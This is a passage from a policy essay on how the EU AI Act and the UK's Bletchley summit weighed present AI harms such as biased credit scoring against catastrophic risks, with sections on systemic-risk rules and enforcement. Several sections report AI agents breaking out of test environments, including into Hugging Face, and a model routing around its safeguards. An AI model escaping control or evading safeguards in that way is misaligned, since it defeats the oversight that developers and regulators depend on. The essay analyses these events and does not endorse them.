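If the bank built its credit score on another company's model, it would have to vouch for training data it had never seen and rely on the model provider to cooperate. France, which took over the Council presidency in January 2022, shifted some of this burden to model providers. Kutterer, whose account covers all three presidencies, reports that the French draft gave general-purpose systems their own title and extended certain high-risk duties to their providers if the systems were used in high-risk settings.

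The Czech presidency kept that extension but left the details to a later implementing act, which avoided a clash between governments with diverging views. Ministers agreed on the text on 6 December 2022, six days after the launch of ChatGPT. As Kutterer points out, the approach still covered only high-risk uses, and providers could avoid regulation by excluding such uses in their own policies. For example, a laboratory could prohibit credit scoring in its terms and then have no obligations to a bank's customers.

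A use policy of this kind might work on a bank, which has lawyers and a regulator and would probably look for another supplier. It would do little to stop a group that wanted to make a weapon, since people planning mass murder would ignore the terms of service. The Czech text relied on providers' promises about use, which are least reliable when the damage could be greatest.

In the changes between the French and Czech drafts, the governments were arguing about who should be responsible for preventing present harms, the company that makes a model or the company that puts it to a sensitive use. The changes were not a retreat from catastrophic risk. The French version would have helped the mortgage applicant, because the laboratory would have had to share responsibility for the score. But the duties it imposed also depended on the list of high-risk uses, and a laboratory could have met all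 of them without testing whether its model gave useful advice on pathogens.

### Vestager's two interviews

By mid-2023, hundreds of scientists and executives had put catastrophic risk on the front pages, and officials could no longer leave it out by default. Vestager, as digital commissioner, then gave reasons for the EU's priorities.

She spoke to the BBC two weeks after the extinction statement, on the eve of a European Parliament vote on the AI Act. In the BBC's *Discrimination bigger concern from AI than human extinction, says EU chief*, she accepted that a risk of extinction "may exist" but thought its likelihood "quite small". Discrimination worried her more. If a bank or a local social-services office uses AI to make decisions about people, she said, those people need to know that it will not treat them worse because of their gender, colour or postcode. She gave the example of a mortgage,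 which the high-risk tier covered.

In the interview, Vestager argued less against catastrophic-risk measures than the headline suggests. She rejected the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had called for, saying that nobody could enforce it and that some developers might use it to get ahead, reasons unrelated to discrimination. She also wanted every developer to accept the same guardrails "so that no-one takes excessive risks". Her clearest disagreement with Parliament was over a present harm, live face recognition. Parliament wanted to ban it almost completely, while she would have allowed it in the search for a missing child or a fleeing terrorist.

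In April 2024 she gave a different defence, just after lecturing at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which Robert Oppenheimer directed after the war. Axios' *AI is repeating A-bomb's story, says EU tech overseer* reports that she compared AI with the atomic bomb. She said both pose broad dangers to humanity, but AI also brings "individual existential risks" when it decides about people's jobs, college places, loans or medical treatment. If governments dealt with the individual threats first, she said, they would have "a much better go" at the threats to humanity.

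Harris had used similar language in London but, unlike Vestager, had not put one kind of threat first. By the time Vestager did so, her priority required no concessions in the AI Act, because Parliament had voted for the final text a month earlier, with rules for the most powerful models in it. She also told Axios that humans had never before faced a technology with "so much power and no defined purpose". This aptly describes the systems that did not fit the Commission's tiers, which were based on purpose.

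Vestager made different arguments in the two interviews. In 2023 she argued that extinction is unlikely and discrimination is not. In 2024 she argued that work on present harms prepares governments for the larger threats. Someone could accept the second argument while thinking catastrophe quite likely, or accept the first without believing that loan rules help prevent an epidemic.

### The argument from low probability

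Whether the argument works depends on what number "quite small" stands for, and a rough calculation shows how much. All the figures in it are invented, and readers can substitute their own.

Suppose that over the next twenty years AI systems would unjustly refuse 20 million Europeans a loan, a job or a benefit, and that an official counts each refusal as a thousandth as bad as a death. The total harm is then equivalent to 20,000 deaths. A good law prevents half of it, the equivalent of 10,000 deaths. Suppose the alternative is a weak rule that makes laboratories test their most capable models and removes only one per cent of whatever risk of extinction there is over the same period. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths this rule prevents depends on that risk as follows.

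| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Deaths avoided by the testing rule | Deaths avoided (equivalent) by the discrimination law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,000,000 | 80,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 8,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 800 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 8 | 10,000 |

The testing rule and the discrimination law break even at a chance of one in 8,000. A higher chance favours the testing rule, and a lower one favours the discrimination law. Most people would call both one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 quite small, so Vestager's words are compatible with either.

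If a commissioner counted only the lives of the roughly 450 million EU citizens she answers to, the break-even chance would rise to about one in 450. If she counted future generations, it would fall a long way. If the testing rule didn't work at all, no probability would justify it. An official could therefore reasonably prefer the discrimination law because she doubts that anyone knows how to make dangerous models safe, even if she thinks the danger is considerable. Vestager's argument was instead about how likely the danger was.

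The best-known reply is "big bang, low bar", the rule about improbable disasters that Price applied to the editors of *Nature*. Vestager was milder than the editors, since she granted that the risk might be real, but Price's point about the burden of proof also applies to her. He borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room admits many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because sending home someone who has had one is much worse. A criminal court accepts the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In both places, how sure people have to be depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and wrongly dismissing the risk of extinction would be worse than any other mistake.

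For example, suppose an official thinks the chance of extinction is one in 10 million, but knows that some serious scientists put it at one in 100. If she gives the scientists a one-in-ten chance of being right, her overall estimate has to be about one in 1,000, because a tenth of one in 100 is one in 1,000 and her own figure adds almost nothing. To stay below the break-even point in the table, she would have to be almost 99 per cent sure that the scientists are wrong. Vestager may have been that sure, but she didn't give the BBC a reason.

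There are fair objections to this reply. The one in 100 figure is itself only a judgement. Price answers that risk managers often have to work with contested estimates, and that engineers had no large trials to draw on before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* either. That is true, but those engineers were worried about a part they had designed, whereas the machine that scientists fear hasn't been built yet. Price also acknowledges that there are leading scientists on both sides, and an official who averaged all their estimates would get a lower figure. Even if his principle justifies some effort, it doesn't show that the effort belongs in a law about loans and job applications.

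A simpler weakness is that Vestager's estimate covered only extinction, and most catastrophes would fall far short of that. A one-in-20 chance of an engineered epidemic that kills 20 million people has an expected toll of one million deaths, the same as a one-in-8,000 chance of extinction.

### The argument from sequence

The argument from sequence doesn't have these difficulties, because it doesn't depend on how likely a catastrophe is. Vestager had used an early form of it in 2023, when she told the BBC it was better to get "80% now than 100% never" and return to the rules later. The argument works only if the tools governments build for present harms are also useful against catastrophe. The enforcement articles in the Slovenian draft, which kept most of the Commission's wording, describe those tools.

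Audits designed for present harms are poorly suited to catastrophic risks. The documentation they require is useful, since a company that has to write down how it built and tested a system will find it easier to answer other questions later. But the tests check a system against its stated purpose. An auditor of the bank's software checks whether the data are representative and the scores accurate. To find out whether a model could help to make a weapon, a tester has to spend days or weeks trying to get dangerous answers out of it, as an attacker would, and needs to know enough biology to recognise one. The European Commission expected outside assessors to need one to two and a half days to review a product's documents, and most high-risk systems would have no outside assessor. Vestager seemed to recognise the gap when she told Axios that it was "really important that a red-teaming sector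 develops".

Incident reports work better. Providers of high-risk systems would have to report a serious incident as soon as they had established a link to their system, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. A similar duty for general-purpose models could reveal near misses, such as a failed cyberattack, before an attack succeeded. But the draft limited banks' reports to breaches of fundamental rights, so reports in the mortgage example would have covered only discrimination. Fifteen days is also a long time during an epidemic or a fast-moving attack. And the method relies on learning from harm after it has happened, which made aviation safe but wouldn't help with a disaster that left no survivors.

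The regulators' powers would carry over best to catastrophic risks, at least on paper. Under the draft, national authorities would get full access to a provider's training and testing data. They could ask for source code, and could run their own tests if the documents were not enough to show a breach of fundamental rights. They could order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, and another article covered systems that complied with every rule but were still dangerous. An authority that suspected a model of helping people make weapons would want all of these powers. However, a recall is much less useful once thousands of people have downloaded the model. The powers also applied only to systems on the market, so they would not cover a model still in training.

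Staffing is a more serious problem. The European Commission expected each country to need between one and 25 full-time staff, with perhaps ten more at EU level. The Council of the European Union's draft required their expertise to include AI, data, fundamental rights, and health and safety standards. A small country with three such officials might supervise its banks well but have nobody who could judge a virology experiment. When the EU later wrote rules for the most powerful models, it created an AI Office inside the Commission to supervise them. This counts against the argument from sequence, because the EU had to build a new institution for the larger risks rather than extend the work of the national authorities.

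Other evidence is more favorable to Vestager. The 2021 proposal contained clear forerunners of the incident reports and corrective measures in the later rules for models that pose what the EU calls systemic risk. More importantly, the EU was already negotiating its bill on present harms when ChatGPT appeared, so officials who wanted rules for general-purpose models could add them to a text that governments and Parliament were about to settle. The United States had no such bill before Congress and had to rely on an executive order, which the next president revoked.

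Vestager's comparison supports only part of her argument. She told Axios that the moment resembled 1955, shortly before governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency, which she said prepared the ground for the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The treaty did follow the agency, which suggests that an institution with modest powers can lead to a stronger agreement. But governments founded the agency partly to keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, so it dealt with catastrophic risk from the start rather than beginning with harms on the scale of a refused mortgage.

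The argument also holds only if the larger danger comes later. In June 2023 nobody expected the AI Act to take effect before 2025, and the EU has since postponed the high-risk duties, so even the work on individual threats that was supposed to come first is late. Price quotes two other researchers, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, on another danger, that decisions made now will heavily constrain later ones. They were writing about technology, but a law can have the same effect. When negotiators turned to the most powerful models in 2023, they could not place them in any of the four tiers and had to add a category based on what a model can do.

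## The EU's systemic-risk rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act gained rules for general-purpose models partly because the European Parliament was slow. EU governments settled their position six days after the launch of ChatGPT, while Parliament was still working on its own. By the time Parliament voted on 14 June 2023, ChatGPT had been out for half a year, and the pause letter and the extinction statement had been published. Kutterer writes that the slower pace gave members a chance to take new developments into account.

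Parliament wanted duties for every provider of a foundation model, regardless of how customers used it. Providers would have to find and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, bring in independent experts, and document the risks they could not remove. Companies whose models generate text or images would also have to disclose that the content was machine-generated, design the model not to produce illegal material, and publish a summary of the copyrighted works in its training data. Members put these duties in the part of the bill on high-risk uses. Kutterer notes that this caused inconsistencies, which were predictable because a foundation model has no particular use. The duties were broad enough to cover both discrimination and engineered epidemics, and they applied to weak models as well as powerful ones.

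On 13 September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted the extinction statement in her annual State of the Union speech to Parliament. Three months earlier Vestager, one of her vice-presidents, had told the BBC that the likelihood of extinction was "quite small". Von der Leyen's quotation did not change the text of the bill, and it is hard to say how much it mattered. But the Commission took part in the negotiations that followed, and its president had now publicly treated extinction as a risk for governments to address.

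That autumn the negotiators moved towards a two-tier approach, with light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable. The heavier tier was the first part of the bill aimed specifically at the models that worried Hinton and Bengio, so governments now had a specific provision they could try to remove or replace.

### The French, German and Italian paper

On 18 November 2023, about three weeks before the last round of talks, the EU's three largest economies, Germany, France and Italy, set out their objections in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. It was a non-paper, an unofficial note that governments circulate during negotiations. The three governments held that the "inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems" and not in the technology itself. They therefore accepted rules for general-purpose systems, meaning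 the products that companies build on models, but wanted to leave the models themselves to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

The mandatory part was a model card, a document describing what a model can do and where its limits lie. It might list the number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets), the intended use, the results of bias studies, and red-team tests for security. A governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report a developer that broke the code of conduct, and the authority would make suspected violations public. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could introduce them after another impact assessment if developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches during an observation period. The governments added that they were "opposed to a two-tier approach for foundation models", without giving a separate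 reason.

Under this plan, a laboratory whose tests showed that its model could help make a weapon would have had to describe the tests in a model card. The governments also wanted codes of conduct to secure models "against abuse", but for an unspecified period, a developer that ignored its code would have faced only bad publicity.

The three governments favoured a law about applications because they wanted a framework in which "European players can emerge" and wanted to spare companies administrative burdens that would slow innovation. Such a law mainly covers credit scores, job rankings and border checks, so the paper's wording might suggest that they preferred to deal with present harms. But they never argued that discrimination or deepfakes were more urgent than catastrophe, and the paper mentions bias only once, as an item on the model card.

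A government most concerned with present harms would also have asked for more protection against them, but the three governments asked for no stronger rules on how AI is used. Under their plan, the bank in the mortgage example would still have been responsible for its credit score, with only a model card for information about the underlying model. Seventeen months earlier, when France held the Council presidency, its draft had moved some of that responsibility to model providers. A presidency drafts compromises for all member states, so France may never have liked that text. But between the two documents, Mistral, which builds large models, was founded in France, and Germany already had a similar company, Aleph Alpha.

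The three governments seem to have used a design meant for present harms to protect industry. The Commission sorted AI by purpose in 2021 because it was thinking about single-task systems. In 2023 the governments treated that choice as a principle that ruled out duties on models. Kutterer calls the regulation of model providers one of the most contentious and heavily lobbied subjects of the negotiations. The governments may also have believed that untested rules would do more harm than good. Neither motive involves giving priority to people whom AI has already harmed.

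### Should the law govern uses or models?

The three governments' claim is reasonable as a general view of regulation. A model doesn't affect mortgage applicants until a bank uses it to score them. The bank chooses to do that, knows who the applicants are and can put a person in charge of the result, so it makes sense to give the bank the duty. Rules on models also burden developers whose customers only want help with spelling. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, made a similar argument the following year when he vetoed a safety bill.

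The claim is a poor guide to catastrophic risk, because the person who causes a harm and the person best able to prevent it may be unconnected. Governments restrict the sale of some fertilisers because bombers can use them, although nearly every buyer is a farmer. The danger lies entirely in the application, but bombers don't tell regulators what they plan to do. Someone who asks a model for help with a pathogen won't either, and a model that escapes during a test has no application yet.

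Having the developer test a model is also cheaper than having every customer test it. If ten thousand companies build on one model, its developer can test it once, with access to training data that none of those companies can see. Kutterer similarly points out that the rules for the most capable models fall on a small number of companies but benefit everyone who builds on their models.

Kutterer also rejects the charge that rules for models abandon the EU's risk-based approach. She argues that systemic risks are not confined to one use, so a law that imposes heavier duties for greater risks has to reach beyond particular uses. That is persuasive, but it doesn't fully answer the three governments. They said that the bill regulated applications and not technology, which was a fair description of the 2021 proposal, and the model rules did change that. Their strongest objection was that the proposed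 norms were untested, and Kutterer herself found in January 2024 that there was no common method for defining systemic risk.

### Why the paper lost

Negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. It set two tiers of rules for general-purpose models, probably in large part because of how the votes stood. The Council cannot pass a law without Parliament, which had already voted for rules on models. France, Germany and Italy together had close to half of the EU's population, but a blocking minority in the Council needs at least four governments. They could perhaps have found a fourth. But all three said they wanted the act, and blocking the deal would have put it at risk because Parliament's last session before the European elections was in April.

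Kutterer suggests that time pressure, the vigorous public discussion of existential risk, and the Digital Services Act also shaped the outcome. That Act, which governs online platforms, already gave the largest platforms extra duties to deal with "systemic risks". Negotiators in a hurry could copy its structure, with general duties for everyone and heavier ones for a few. If she is right, both the warnings of 2023 and this precedent helped get a catastrophic-risk measure into EU law.

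The three governments got some of what they wanted. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which resembles the self-regulation in the paper, except that legal duties back it. A developer can contest its model's place in the upper tier. The negotiators considered thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ operations of training compute and chose one near the top of that range, which limited the heavier duties to a few companies.

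By the four questions, three governments tried to remove a catastrophic-risk measure that was under discussion, but they did not name present harms as their reason. The measure survived, perhaps in a milder form. This was a failed attempt at deregulation, made to sound more respectable by appeal to the use-based design.

### How a model comes under the rules

Suppose a laboratory trains a model using 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and plans to sell access to it in Europe. The model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into their products, so it meets the act's definition of a general-purpose AI model. The laboratory must document how it trained and tested the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, whatever risk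 the model poses.

The heavier tier applies to models with "high-impact capabilities", which the legislators defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. They reasoned that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 111*), almost the opposite of what the three governments had claimed.

Capability is hard to measure, so the act uses training computation as a proxy for it. Under the rule in the European Commission's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. That is a tenth of the main threshold in Biden's executive order. A computing cluster just large enough to trigger that order's reporting duty would pass the European threshold in about 28 hours at full theoretical speed. The laboratory in the example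 has used three times the European threshold, so the presumption applies.

According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a laboratory can contest its model's classification as a systemic risk, but it would have to show from the model's capabilities that there is no such risk despite the amount of compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can change the threshold as technology improves.

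The EU will probably need to look beyond its training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify dangerous models. Kutterer notes that developers can train a smaller model on more and better data until it outperforms a larger one, and she expects a compute threshold to become less useful over time. A model well below the threshold could then be more dangerous than those above it, and supervision would depend on the EU's scientific panel noticing the danger.

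To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and have a significant effect on the EU market. In the December 2023 text, as Kutterer describes it, that effect had to come from both a model's reach and actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The final wording, which Springlex's *Article 51* reproduces, replaces "and" with "or", so either one can now be the source of the effect. This helps the rules cover catastrophic risks, because a model need not have a wide reach to count if one of its few customers wants to use it to start an epidemic. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the products and companies that depend on the model.

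The word "specific" is harder to interpret. Kutterer examined the risks that OpenAI had listed for GPT-4, including bias, disinformation, weapons and cyberattacks, and observed that most had already appeared in smaller models. The one newly observed risk came from connecting the model to other systems, which let it find dangerous alternatives to what its safeguards blocked. Self-replication was still hypothetical. On a strict reading, a regulator might have to ignore discrimination by a powerful model because weaker models discriminate too, and the category would cover little except new and possibly catastrophic dangers. A looser reading also covers harms that weaker models already cause.

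The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the large-scale risks that providers must address, including disasters involving chemical, biological or nuclear material, cyberattacks, models that escape human control, the manipulation of people, and damage to fundamental rights. The last of these brings present harms into the systemic-risk tier. The first three correspond closely to the two routes to catastrophe, misuse and loss of control, that the 2021 tiers left out.

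A provider in the upper tier has four additional duties:

- to evaluate the model, including with red-team tests;
- to assess and reduce systemic risks;
- to track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office;
- to secure the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

Biden's order required companies to report their test results. The AI Act also requires them to act on those results, although each company makes the first judgement about how much action is enough.

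The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out procedures for meeting these duties. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and its signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They assess other risks, including those to fundamental rights, when a particular model raises them. So even under the looser definition of systemic risk, the code is strictest about dangers that could kill large numbers of people.

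Signing the code is voluntary. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, while X signed only the safety chapter and Meta signed none of it. X therefore accepted the commitments on catastrophic risk but declined those on copyright and transparency. Meta still has the same legal duties and must show by other means that it fulfils them.

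### Two calendars

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed most of the Act's rules on high-risk uses but left its rules on general-purpose models unchanged. This amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start.

| Rules | Start under the 2024 act | Start since the Omnibus |
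|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including systemic risk | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems for non-consensual intimate imagery and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

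Vestager had argued that governments should deal with threats to individuals first, which would help them manage threats to humanity better. The EU has ended up doing the reverse. A woman whose bank scores her mortgage application unfairly in early 2027 can rely on older discrimination laws, but the AI Act's rules for credit scoring will not yet bind the bank. The bank's duty to assess the effect on her fundamental rights before using such a system also starts on 2 December 2027. In November 2026 the Commission was still asking for comments on a form for that assessment (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

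The legislators gave practical reasons. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, several countries had been slow to set up their authorities, and compliance was becoming more burdensome than expected. The model rules depended less on those standards and national authorities, because a single AI Office supervises them and the companies already had a code of practice to follow. This explanation doesn't suggest that fear of catastrophe had pushed present harms aside.

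Some officials had wanted the standards finished instead. In September 2025 Henna Virkkunen, Vestager's successor as commissioner for digital policy, opposed a delay and said that the standards had to be ready and the national authorities in place (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*). The Commission proposed the Omnibus two months later anyway.

The timing also counts against catastrophe as the cause. The Commission made its proposal on 19 November 2025, and the Council of the EU's *Timeline* records that governments gave their final approval on 29 June 2026. OpenAI's agents didn't break into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, until July. Worry about powerful models was already growing, particularly after Anthropic revealed what its Mythos model could do, and it may have made the model rules harder to change. But it can't explain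 why the Commission wanted to postpone credit-scoring rules in autumn 2025.

A better explanation is who would bear the cost of complying. The high-risk duties fall on banks, employers, software firms and public offices across Europe, whereas the systemic-risk rules fall on a handful of developers, most of them American. In 2023, France, Germany and Italy cited the need for European innovation in opposing rules on models, but praised rules on applications. By 2026, much the same concern about burdens had delayed the rules on applications, which is further evidence that the 2023 paper had little to do with protecting people from present harms.

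The Omnibus also narrowed some of the AI Act's older rules on high-risk systems. Software that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a "safety component", so fewer systems will be high-risk. Other changes help people whom AI treats unfairly. Companies and public bodies that use high-risk systems, as well as the makers of other AI systems, may now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Without such data, a bank cannot easily discover that its software gives one ethnic group lower scores.

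The ban on intimate imagery is the clearest sign that legislators still cared about present harms. Parliament and the Council added it during the negotiations, citing an "urgent need" to prohibit "nudification" applications, which make a clothed person appear naked. Sexualised images made with X's Grok tool had recently angered the public. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation of X in January 2026 after the images appeared on the platform. This harm had identifiable victims, most of them women and girls, and legislators could ban the applications without waiting for a committee to finish a technical standard.

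The new ban departs from the principle that law should look only at intended applications. A provider breaks it by selling a system meant to produce such material, or by selling a system for another purpose without reasonable safeguards when such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result. A company that markets an image generator to advertisers is therefore responsible for what abusers can predictably do with it. Legislators allowed developers to build the capability but not to release it without safeguards. This is close to the reasoning behind the systemic-risk rules, applied to a harm that has already happened many times.

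The ban started to apply on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the same day the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. A company that breaks the AI Act's ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk, is lower, at €15 million or 3 per cent.

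The rules for general-purpose models also have a delay. Providers that had a model on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The delay matters least for the models that most worry regulators, because developers replace their best models every few months.

### Enforcement since August 2026

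The AI Office gained its powers over model providers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrections and impose fines. A further regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out how a provider must give evaluators access to a model and how the Commission runs proceedings that may end in a fine. The office has 40 people for this work, out of a staff of 140 (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). That is a small number to supervise the world's leading laboratories, though it is four times the extra EU staff that the Commission estimated in 2021 it would need for the whole act.

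Mätzler, who represents model providers in Europe, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. In one, the AI Office asked providers how they secured their models, used independent evaluators and monitored models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. The AI Office thus began with both catastrophic risk and copyright.

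The break-ins soon made the safety questions more pressing. On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told reporters it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. A recall could stop a company from selling a model in Europe, but it would do less about a model that had broken out of a laboratory in California, where the company might keep testing it.

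The Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss of control, whether people can still monitor the newest models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI. The panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the two researchers Price had quoted on how early decisions constrain later ones.

Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Euronews, as relayed in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient. "Investigating" may be too strong, because a request for information is a step before formal proceedings, and on 9 November Virkkunen was still calling investigations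 a possible next step.

She was speaking to journalists in Lisbon, three days after the Commission sent the two companies further questions. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she says that both had reported incidents as the act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A duty to report incidents can't work well if companies don't notice them. According to Uuk, the new questions covered how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

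It is uncertain whether the rules apply to these break-ins, which happened during tests. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exempts testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's answer that the EU would not apply the rules during the test phase, but would apply them once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face.

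The official's reading makes sense as policy, because a model that attacks a company's servers does the same damage whether or not it is on sale. Its legal basis is weaker, because the exclusion depends on whether the developer has put the model on the market, and an escape doesn't count as doing so. The Commission would have a stronger case if the same model was already on sale during testing or went on sale afterwards. If the model was never released as a product, the lawyers may well be right, and the EU's rules on loss of control would then apply only after the stage at which these models first escaped.

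## The AI summits and the United Kingdom's AI institute

EU negotiators added rules on catastrophic risk to a bill about present harms, whereas the British government started with catastrophic risk. When Sunak invited governments, companies and researchers to Bletchley Park in November 2023, his officials put that risk on the agenda and left most present harms off it.

### Bletchley

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants, defined AI safety as preventing any harm from AI, whether to one person or the whole world. But the organisers limited the summit mostly to frontier models and two routes to catastrophe, misuse and loss of control.

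The organisers said they did not mean to minimise bias, misinformation or mass automation, which they thought were "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country at home. They cited work by the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7, and a British white paper on regulation. They also wanted a small meeting of about 100 people, which was a practical reason for a short agenda. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that some of the existing forums mainly dealt with other aspects of AI governance, so a meeting on frontier models filled a gap.

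Whether this division of labour was fair to people harmed by AI depends on what the other processes achieved. In September 2024 the Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy for signature, and Britain signed it. The domestic half of the plan achieved less. In the white paper, ministers had asked existing regulators to apply non-binding principles, and no general AI law followed. If an algorithm selects a British worker for dismissal, the worker still relies mainly on employment, equality and data-protection law.

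The summit's first day included four roundtables on risk. Three dealt with possible causes of catastrophe: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, and loss of control. The fourth covered AI's effects on society, including crime, elections and inequality. The UK government published the chairs' summaries in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) as the summit's host, not as a statement of its own policy.

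The conclusions about catastrophe were fairly cautious. The misuse group thought that models like GPT-4 made attacks "slightly easier" for unskilled people and that the risk would grow. The group on loss of control, chaired by Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, found existing systems relatively easy to control, partly because they usually failed at long plans. It concluded that these systems posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule one out for future models. According to its summary, governments might need greater restrictions on some frontier development, or "potentially even a pause", which had been the main demand of the pause letter seven months earlier.

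Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the society group. Its summary calls AI's societal risks "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Harris also used the word "existential" for present harms in her London speech that day. The group mostly wanted governments to make better use of existing rules, for example by clarifying how privacy and liability law applies to AI. It also wanted ordinary citizens on government advisory boards.

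Many campaigners thought one roundtable out of four was far too little. Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, Amnesty International and Mozilla, sent Sunak an open letter. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes it at length. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that focused on remote risks from systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. They wrote that many people already felt AI's harms, such as being "fired from your job by algorithm" or unfairly profiled for a loan because of their postcode.

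The signatories also argued that dealing with these harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". Vestager made the same argument the following April. Its weakness is that tools built for present harms often don't work against catastrophe.

Some critics suspected that the government preferred to discuss dangers it wasn't responsible for. Amnesty International (2023) pointed out that Sunak had just promoted AI as a way to "clamp down on benefit fraudsters". Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, which helped coordinate the open letter, said public bodies were already exposing citizens to automated error and bias "on a massive scale". Officials who talk about rogue superintelligence can avoid explaining how their own departments' software decides whom to investigate. That is a good reason to examine the software, but it doesn't make the warnings about superintelligence less likely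 to be right.

The complaint about who was invited is harder to answer than the one about the agenda. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, held a roundtable with civil-society groups before the summit. But the government's partners for its four official preparatory events were the Alan Turing Institute, the trade association techUK and two national academies. None represents workers or people denied a benefit by an algorithm. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, Jack Stilgoe of University College London suggests other priorities, including deepfake abuse, labour rights and privacy.

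Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. It covers both present and catastrophic harms, but does not use the word "existential". The governments called human rights, fairness, bias and privacy "critically important" issues that need to be addressed. They also said that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and that understanding this danger was "especially urgent".

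Both parts of the governments' agenda for action concerned frontier models. They planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies that included safety tests and more transparency from developers. For bias and privacy, they mainly welcomed work going on elsewhere. Even the agenda on frontier models was not binding, and the signatories also recommended a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation.

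The Bletchley summit shows what its hosts cared about most, but it is weak evidence that attention to catastrophic risk distracts from present harms. The organisers did not drop a measure on present harms, because none was ready for governments to adopt there.

### The Lords committee's reply

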